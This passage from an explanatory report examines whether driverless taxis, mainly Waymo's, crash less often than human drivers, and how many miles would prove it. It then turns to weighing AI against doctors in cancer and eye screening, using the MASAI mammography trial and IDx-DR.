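Police records in California also miss many crashes that only damage property, as Waymo pointed out in 2025. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The IIHS rates fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53 percent of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 41 percent in Austin, where the police use the same $1,000 damage threshold. If the share in San Francisco were also 41 percent, the human rate would be about 3.1 instead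 of 2.4, and Waymo's advantage would be about 50 percent.

The official mileage for the San Francisco area also jumped 28 percent in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect that an error or a change in how the state reports mileage may have caused jumps like this one.

The two methods still give different results for injuries, mainly because their human benchmarks are very different. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives the most weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The published methods don't show exactly how much of the gap geography explains, because the mileage sources and years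 also differ.

Waymo's benchmark is better in principle, since driving in the centre of San Francisco differs from driving in its suburbs. But it makes San Francisco look like Waymo's best large market, and it depends on a model that the company's researchers built. Someone who distrusts that model could instead compare Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the IIHS rate for human drivers, corrected for unreported injuries. Waymo's rate would then be 64 percent lower.

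### Who hits whom

Crash rates that ignore fault can't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes or merely avoid other people's mistakes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40 percent less often, but there were only 13 such crashes, so this difference could be luck. These figures give no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers are, a common worry because a cautious robot might brake abruptly.

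Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did not use mileage, so the study could include every company. Jang used a language model to sort 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type, then compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half the share of automated-car crashes that they did of human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 percent of the human share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another car, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

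A breakdown of crashes by type doesn't show how often a fleet crashes. Left-turn crashes could be a small share of a fleet's total simply because it had many crashes of another kind. Waymo also accounted for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's sample, so these results are mostly about Waymo too.

Jang also found a problem with the companies' written accounts. According to separate data on which part of each car made contact, the automated car hit the other car in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the written accounts. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues used the written accounts to judge who hit whom, so they may have made Waymo look somewhat better than it was.

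Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies of claims. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo employees co-authored both studies, so neither is an independent check.

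### Which human drivers?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average is different from driving as well as a person can. The average also includes old cars without modern safety features, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from its cars being new.

The second Swiss Re study tested whether Waymo had fewer claims because its cars were newer. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

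Nobody can make as good a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Police may record how many drunk drivers crash, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles people drive drunk, which nobody records. Waymo compares its cars in simulations with a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. The company says no public source covers both crashes and mileage for professional taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, though Teoh and colleagues cite a benchmark that University of Michigan researchers built in 2023 from data on ride-hailing drivers.

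We don't have the right figures for good drivers, but suppose they have half as many serious-injury crashes as the average driver. Their rate would be 0.105 per million miles, or about 29 crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 3, which is about 90 percent fewer than the good drivers would have and 95 percent fewer than average drivers would. With so few crashes, chance may have kept Waymo's count low. But even if its long-run average over that distance were nine, near the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, it would still have about 70 percent fewer than the good drivers. To match Waymo's actual record, good drivers would have to average 90 million miles between serious-injury crashes, compared with fewer than 5 million for the average driver.

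Halving the benchmark matters more for injuries of any kind. The human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 1.9, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 64 percent.

An official can compare driverless taxis with the average human driver if the taxis will replace a typical mix of drivers, including drunk ones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional needs a stricter benchmark, but she still has good reason to think the Waymo is less likely to be in a serious crash, unless her driver is extraordinarily good.

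### Slow streets and empty cars

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare Waymo with ordinary human driving, because Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo has removed freeways from the human figures, but those figures still include fast main roads. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. At least a fifth of human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had none.

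Adjusting for location only partly corrects for this, since half a square mile can contain both a fast road and quiet side streets. Faster crashes also do more harm, so slow streets probably contribute more to the serious-injury figures than to the others. Nobody has published human mileage by speed limit in a form that would show how much more.

Waymo's cars also drive about half their miles in California with nobody inside, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Zipper. He compares a robotaxi that carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty with an ordinary taxi that carries the same passengers plus a driver. The ordinary taxi has three times as many people in it on average, so he would expect the robotaxi to do a third as much harm to its occupants even if it crashed just as often.

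Waymo replies that its figures also count injuries to people outside its cars. It adds that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes that inflate an airbag are down by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. The reply is convincing about crashes, but empty cars do reduce injuries. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human-driven ones, and that this gap shrinks by 42 percent when only occupied driverless cars are counted.

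In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. If those crashes had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied cars did, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be roughly 74 percent instead of 81 percent. The official can count it as a real benefit when an empty car crashes without hurting anyone, but this is irrelevant to the passenger's safety because she will be in the car.

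Combining these objections means removing the correction for unreported injuries and the adjustment for location, halving the human rate, and raising Waymo's rate to account for empty cars. Waymo's advantage for injuries of any kind then falls to about 6 percent. This test is deliberately unfair, since Waymo had good reasons for both the correction and the adjustment. Waymo never corrected serious injuries for underreporting, so that step doesn't apply to them, and the other steps would still leave it with about 80 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. The advantage in serious injuries is therefore much harder to explain away than the precise figure of 82 percent for all injuries, which depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

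Some critics accept the per-mile rates but worry about total deaths and injuries. Koopman prefers to count deaths per person, because convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more. At Waymo's injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if each mile of human driving were replaced by more than 5.6 Waymo miles. Empty trips between passengers are unlikely to add that much. But someone who would otherwise have taken a train isn't replacing a human driver, so her ride adds to the traffic.

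Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that nobody outside Waymo knows how much its remote staff contribute to its safety record. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry best practices. A comparison with human drivers should credit Waymo with the crashes those workers prevent, because passengers rely on the whole service. But the record may worsen if Waymo adds cars faster than remote staff.

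### Who supplies the numbers?

In January 2026, six months before the IIHS study, Liu also complained that Waymo controls the information it releases and that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo answered that it publishes crash and location data that anyone can download. Teoh and colleagues have since shown that outsiders can get a similar result, but they still had to take the mileage from Waymo, and two of them had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to produce its whole advantage in injury crashes. That seems very unlikely, though a smaller error would be harder to notice.

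Other companies' crash rates often can't be calculated, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues judged that 10 of the crashes by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were worth reporting to the police. That would be a good record over 10 million miles and a terrible one over 1 million. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Zoox's or Tesla's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. Nevada nevertheless gave Tesla permission for five times as many cars as Waymo.

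Tesla's published safety comparisons have mainly covered cars in which a human supervises its driver-assistance software, so they provide little evidence about its driverless taxis. Tesla also reports miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which can mislead. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000.

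Mandatory crash reports are unreliable if companies leave things out of them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it hadn't been entirely truthful about the crash, and NHTSA also took action because the company hadn't fully reported it.

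A researcher who read an account of this crash that left out the dragging could have blamed only the human driver and missed what the robotaxi did wrong, although a simple count of crashes would have included it either way. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the accounts in the study, and a few entirely. They want NHTSA to forbid complete redactions and to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

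## How much evidence is enough, and how long does it stay valid?

A fleet can go a month without a serious crash because it drives well or because it was lucky. Premise 4 of the comparative argument requires enough exposure to make luck a poor explanation, and premise 5 requires future driving to resemble the driving that produced the record. Waymo has driven easily enough miles to rule out luck for serious injuries on city streets, but not for deaths, and those miles provide little evidence about freeways or snow.

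### The rule of three

Statisticians usually model rare events such as crashes with the Poisson distribution. It assumes that a fleet has a constant long-run crash rate and that one crash makes another neither more nor less likely. If the rate is λ crashes per mile and the fleet drives n miles, the expected number of crashes is λn. The probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

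where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. A fleet that averages four crashes a year will have none in about 2 percent of years, and eight or more in about 5 percent.

Suppose a fleet has had no crashes in n miles. Setting k = 0 in the formula gives the probability of that record, P(0) = e^(−λn). This probability falls as the true rate λ rises, and it reaches 5 percent when λn = 2.996, or about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

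A company whose cars have driven 10 million miles without a serious crash can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars' serious crash rate is below 0.3 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's cities is 0.21, so this record wouldn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

### Why RAND asked for billions of miles

Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safer than human drivers. Even if the cars never killed anyone, they would need to drive about 275 million miles to show this with 95% confidence, according to the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to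 cover that distance.

Cars that sometimes kill people need far more miles. If H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the distance required is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (its power). For a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, λ is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces n to 5 billion miles, but the study has only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

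Small improvements are extremely hard to prove because halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed. If a fleet of 100 self-driving cars had 5 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving. Improvements in injury and crash rates take fewer miles to prove because injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths.

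| What the cars have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers also changes while self-driving cars are accumulating miles. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. If a fleet took decades to show that it was safer than the drivers of 2013, it might no longer be safer than the human drivers on the road by then.

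*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this calculation, along with similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's formula gives a requirement of about 177 million miles. That must be too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Using the Poisson distribution directly gives about 580 million.

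A large fleet can therefore drive enough miles to demonstrate a big improvement. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the company's total would pass 580 million miles in under two years, but would take about 60 years to reach 11 billion.

### Three serious crashes and an unknown number of deaths

Waymo's cars had 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. One of the 3 was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

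The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the long-run average at which three or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5 percent chance, about 8.8. The lower end is the average at which three or more crashes would have the same chance, about 0.6. Dividing both by the 58 crashes expected from human drivers shows that Waymo's true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. If its cars crashed as often as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a billion billion.

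This interval accounts only for chance, so the true figure could still fall outside it if the human benchmark is wrong. It also assumes that crashes are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that driving data can cluster by route or weather and may contain correlated failures. A fleet's cars run much the same software, so one fault can affect several of them at once, as may have happened when three Waymo taxis drove into the same closed construction zone. The true uncertainty could therefore be larger than the interval suggests.

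Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish one. A rough calculation shows why. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) reports that one vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven nationally in 2009. This unit fits Waymo's data because it counts vehicles in crashes rather than deaths. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 4.2 such crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

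Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles. If there had been no more by June 2026, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would still have had about a one in five chance of doing at least that well. The 95 percent interval would run from 94 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 73 percent more. The human rate used here is the national one, which includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't a good benchmark for city taxis.

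The first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco in January 2025, Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car and a dog. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the company's method counts the crash against it because the taxi was hit and someone died. The human benchmark counts the other cars in the line the same way. When a fleet has had only a few fatal crashes, its record can depend on where its cars happened to be waiting.

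The serious-injury data limit how high Waymo's rate of fatal crashes could be. Every fatal crash also counts as a "serious injury or worse" crash, and the upper end of the interval for those was 8.8. Waymo's long-run rate of fatal crashes is therefore unlikely to be much more than twice the national human rate. This assumes Waymo has obtained the police reports for all its worst crashes, since it lists a crash as "unknown" until it has the report.

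### Older results from aviation

Aircraft engineers had run into the same problem long before RAND did. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of two 1993 papers that reached the same conclusion, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered software that an airliner can't safely fly without. Engineers aim for such software to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single test rig. Using several versions written by separate teams doesn't avoid the problem, because proving that the versions fail independently would also take an impossible amount of testing.

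Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need 99,000 failure-free hours to have a 99 percent chance of lasting the next 1,000.

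Ladkin was replying to Phil Koopman, who had called RAND's paper dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin thought neither its questions nor its answers were dated. He is right about the arithmetic, at least for small improvements. However, RAND was asking whether a company could prove its cars safe before the public used them. Waymo has collected its driverless miles on public streets, mostly while running a taxi service, so its passengers and everyone else on the road have been exposed to the risk while it gathered the evidence.

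### What can make up for missing miles?

Counting crashes instead of deaths reduces the number of miles needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from killing people. On RAND's figures, about 1 million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year.

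This assumes that the same proportion of crashes would be fatal, which may not be true. About 1.6 percent of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7 percent for human drivers, so predicting its serious crashes from its injury rate would have given too high a number. A similar prediction for deaths could be too low. If both of those known fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, two thirds of its serious crashes were fatal. For human drivers, the proportion is roughly one in fourteen, based on the national fatal crash rate and Waymo's own benchmark for serious crashes. Three crashes are too few to show a pattern, but it would be a mistake to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 percent.

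Researchers can also reconstruct fatal crashes and test whether the software would have avoided them. Waymo did this for crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, since a car that doesn't speed or drink should avoid many deaths. But the test only covers crashes that people have had, so it can't reveal mistakes the software might make that people rarely do. It also depends on Waymo's simulation being realistic.

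A broader simulation can reveal new mistakes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a virtual copy of a test site in Michigan and filled it with simulated human traffic. Crashes are so rare that most of the simulated driving would have been uneventful, so the researchers made other road users behave dangerously more often and then corrected for this. Suppose a dangerous lane change happens once in 100,000 miles of real traffic and once in 100 miles of the simulation. Each crash it causes in the simulation then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

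Liu and colleagues used simulation to test Autoware.Universe, a free, downloadable driving system. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic skills and had about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which its developers then fixed. Simulation can evidently expose a bad driving system before it hurts anyone.

It is harder to use simulation to prove that a good system is safe. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. This match is a useful check, but it doesn't show that people would behave the same way around a driverless car, or that the simulation includes whatever will cause the next death. The tests also covered only daytime driving in dry weather at up to 30 miles per hour.

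The last option is to combine the miles with what engineers already believe about the system. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a "prior", which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results. An optimistic prior can make a short test look convincing, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes a conservative method. The assessor only has to defend a limited claim, such as being 80 percent sure that the failure rate is below some figure, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits that claim.

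The conservative method can support useful conclusions from limited prior knowledge, but only for some levels of required safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods for a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number RAND's 5-billion-mile example would produce. The result is also poorly supported if the assessor has no good evidence for their 80 percent confidence.

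### After a software update

Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives within a few days, while a person who has driven safely for twenty years changes little in that time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* therefore limits its results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

In its comparison, Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions. The company says it does this mainly because its mileage has grown so quickly that recent versions carry the most weight, and because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part to measure anything. It also notes that safety researchers often pool data on products from different manufacturers, for example when estimating how many crashes automatic emergency braking prevents.

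Pooling data across software versions is reasonable for estimating the effect of Waymo's service so far, but it could hide a bad update. If a new version made serious crashes five times as likely, raising the rate from 0.011 to 0.055 per million miles, the fleet would still have a 58 percent chance of having no serious crash in its first 10 million miles. A crash-free start would therefore be very weak evidence that the update had not made things worse.

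Less serious crashes could provide an earlier warning. At Waymo's current rate, its cars have about 7 injury crashes every 10 million miles, and a fivefold increase to 34 would be obvious. This only works if the fault also causes less serious crashes, and a fault that appeared only at high speed, or only when a person was lying in the road, might not. Waymo says it evaluates each new version before release using methods other than the crash comparison, so anyone who trusts the next version is relying partly on those tests.

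### New roads, weather and cities

Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which they measured it. If only the mix of conditions changes, researchers can adjust for it, as with the hypothetical fleet that was about to drive more in the rain.

More miles in familiar conditions don't show how well a fleet drives in conditions where it has no record. Waymo's current cities get very little snow, so neither its own figures nor the human ones include driving in it. Another 200 million miles in Phoenix wouldn't change that. Waymo also excludes freeways from its comparison. A car that is good at junctions and at watching for pedestrians may still fail to notice that road crews have closed a lane ahead.

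A new city often falls between these extremes, because much of the driving is familiar. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's rate of injury crashes over its first 8.6 million miles was 87 percent below the human rate, close to its average elsewhere. It had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. This is good evidence that Waymo's record on city streets carries over to another warm American city, at least for injuries.

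Before a fleet has any local record, an assessor can give partial credit for miles driven elsewhere. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much credit to give. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, which reduces the share of difficult situations from 14 to 9 percent. If the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, the paper calculates that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones.

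The old record helps surprisingly little, even though the new conditions are easier. Collecting more winter data eventually stops helping, because the result also depends on how sure the assessor is about how the seasons compare. A car moving from summer to winter wouldn't benefit from its old record in this way unless there was good reason to think that winter was no worse. The example also assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

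Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes discounting a record according to how similar the old and new cities are. The work is meant for insurers, who have to set a price before the first taxi arrives. It starts from a formula they already use to decide how much weight Z to give a city's own record:

Z = w / (w + K)

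Here w is the amount of driving in the city. K is larger when crash rates fluctuate a lot within each city and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ a lot. The rest of the weight goes to the average for all cities. Phoenix, with an estimated 47 million miles, had a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with 7 million, had 0.12.

A new city has no miles, so its weight would be zero. Jang therefore adds a measure of similarity. A neural network turns data on each city's roads, pedestrians and past crashes into a list of numbers, and the similarity S between two cities is

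S = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their lists and ℓ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cities have a similarity of 1. Boston and San Francisco have 0.87, while Los Angeles and San Francisco have 0.54.

If there is only one old city, let a be the logarithm of the ratio of its crash rate to the fleet's average rate. The prediction for the new city is S × a, with a variance of σ²(1 − S²), where σ measures how much cities usually differ. If there are several old cities, the method weights each by its similarity to the new city and to the other old cities.

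Suppose a fleet averages 4 crashes per million miles overall but only 2 per million in the old city. The table uses Jang's estimate of 0.38 for σ and treats the old city's rate as known exactly.

| Similarity of the new city | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.87 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| 0.54 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 5.1 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.9 to 8.4 |

As similarity falls, the prediction moves towards the fleet's average and becomes less certain. This is reasonable for an ordinary new city, but it could be badly wrong for the first city with heavy snow, because even at zero similarity the method assumes that the new city differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

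There isn't yet much evidence that the similarity scores improve predictions. Jang tested the method by leaving out each of four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. The method did no better than a simpler model that treated all cities as equally similar. According to Jang's simulations, it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect an advantage. The forecasts for new cities also look too low. The central estimate for Boston is 1.2 reported crashes per million miles, while the four existing cities had between 2.9 and 10.2.

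Jang also warns that the scores may miss risks specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. The same risks got Waymo barred from California's freeways. Two roads can be similar on the measures that predict human crashes but differ in the conditions the software handles badly.

### Waiting for fatality data

Regulators could refuse to let a company expand its fleet until it has shown that the fleet kills fewer people. Deaths are the worst outcome, and regulators can't simply apply the injury results to them. But a company can't collect fatality data without driving, so in practice waiting means keeping the fleet small while it collects more miles. Kalra and Paddock doubted that any method could settle the question before release, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo argues for expanding sooner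 and cites another RAND study, which found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm.

The harm from waiting for more evidence depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose the official caps Waymo at 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year. The company would need about six more years to reach 580 million miles, and that would be enough only if its cars really had about 80 percent fewer deaths. Meanwhile, people would drive many of the miles that a larger fleet could have covered. On Waymo's figures, people would have about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death in every 100 million of those miles than Waymo's cars would.

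Waymo's record is consistent with a fatal crash rate as high as twice the human rate. At that rate, there would be about 1.7 more fatal crashes per 100 million miles, but about 20 fewer crashes with serious, non-fatal injuries. Many people would reject that trade. However, for fatal crashes to be that frequent, Waymo's true rate of serious crashes would have to be nearly three times what it has been so far, and every one of those crashes would have to be fatal. Even if all three of its actual serious crashes had killed someone, that would still be fewer than the 4.2 fatal crashes expected at the national human rate.

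The injury data are a good enough reason to let Waymo expand on city streets like those it already uses, provided that someone keeps counting deaths and can stop the expansion if there are too many. The same argument doesn't apply to freeways, because Waymo hasn't published a comparison of injuries there.

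## What counts as fewer errors in medicine and surgery?

A doctor reading a scan can make two kinds of error, whereas injury crashes can all be counted as one kind. The doctor can miss a disease that is there (a false negative) or report one that isn't (a false positive). An AI could make fewer errors in total than she does and still miss more of the people who are ill.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each examine the same 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill.

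| | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 40 |
| All errors | 92 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90.9% | 96.0% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the reader identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy people the reader clears. The AI makes about half as many errors as the doctor but misses two and a half times as many ill people. Since 990 of the 1,000 people are healthy, the total number of errors depends mostly on how often each reader labels healthy people as ill. A program that labeled everyone healthy would make only 10 errors, fewer than either the AI or the doctor.

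Choosing between the doctor and the AI therefore requires judging how bad each kind of error is. If missing one ill person is as bad as C false alarms, the doctor's errors are as bad as 2C + 90 false alarms and the AI's are as bad as 5C + 40. These are equal when C is about 17. For a fast-growing cancer, where a false alarm means a second scan, most people would put C well above 17 and choose the doctor. For a mild illness where a false alarm can lead to an operation, they might choose the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the same trade-off in breast screening, where higher sensitivity can mean more effective treatment and higher specificity spares healthy women anxiety and unnecessary, invasive procedures.

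The result also depends on how common the illness is. In a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, the AI would make more errors than the doctor (about 132 versus 113), even with each one's sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

Most AIs that read scans produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient needs more tests. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also gives more healthy people false alarms. If the AI in the example could miss only 2 people with fewer than 90 false alarms, it would be better than the doctor, however the harm of a missed illness compares with that of a false alarm. Researchers often summarise all the possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.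 But a hospital has to pick one threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how many ill people the AI would miss at that threshold.

### A trial of 105,934 women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested AI in a working screening programme in southwest Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women at four sites either to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, a program that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

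The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers for false alarms and interval cancers are derived from the figures published in these papers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
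|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. It took a very large trial to establish the gain in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference that chance could still plausibly explain.

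This gain would not have shown up in an overall error rate. Interval cancers and false alarms add up to 854 errors with AI and 858 without, or about 16 per 1,000 women in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and they narrowly could. This result makes it unlikely that AI raises the rate much, but it doesn't show that AI lowers it. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48, though the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

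Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Counting both kinds, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. So many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next screening.

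Finding those cancers early could save lives if they were going to become dangerous. But some might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily, a problem known as overdiagnosis. The types of tumour give some reason for optimism. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade and so more likely to become invasive. Sensitivity includes every detected cancer, whether or not finding it helped the woman, so the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent can't show how many women benefited. Measuring that would take longer follow-up, including a count of deaths.

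MASAI also doesn't show how well the AI would do alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, one of which used AI.

### Results without a clinician

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

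Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten such offices. They set two minimum scores in advance, 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, and didn't require the program to beat doctors. It scored 87.2 and 90.7 percent. The confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could have been slightly below the minimum.

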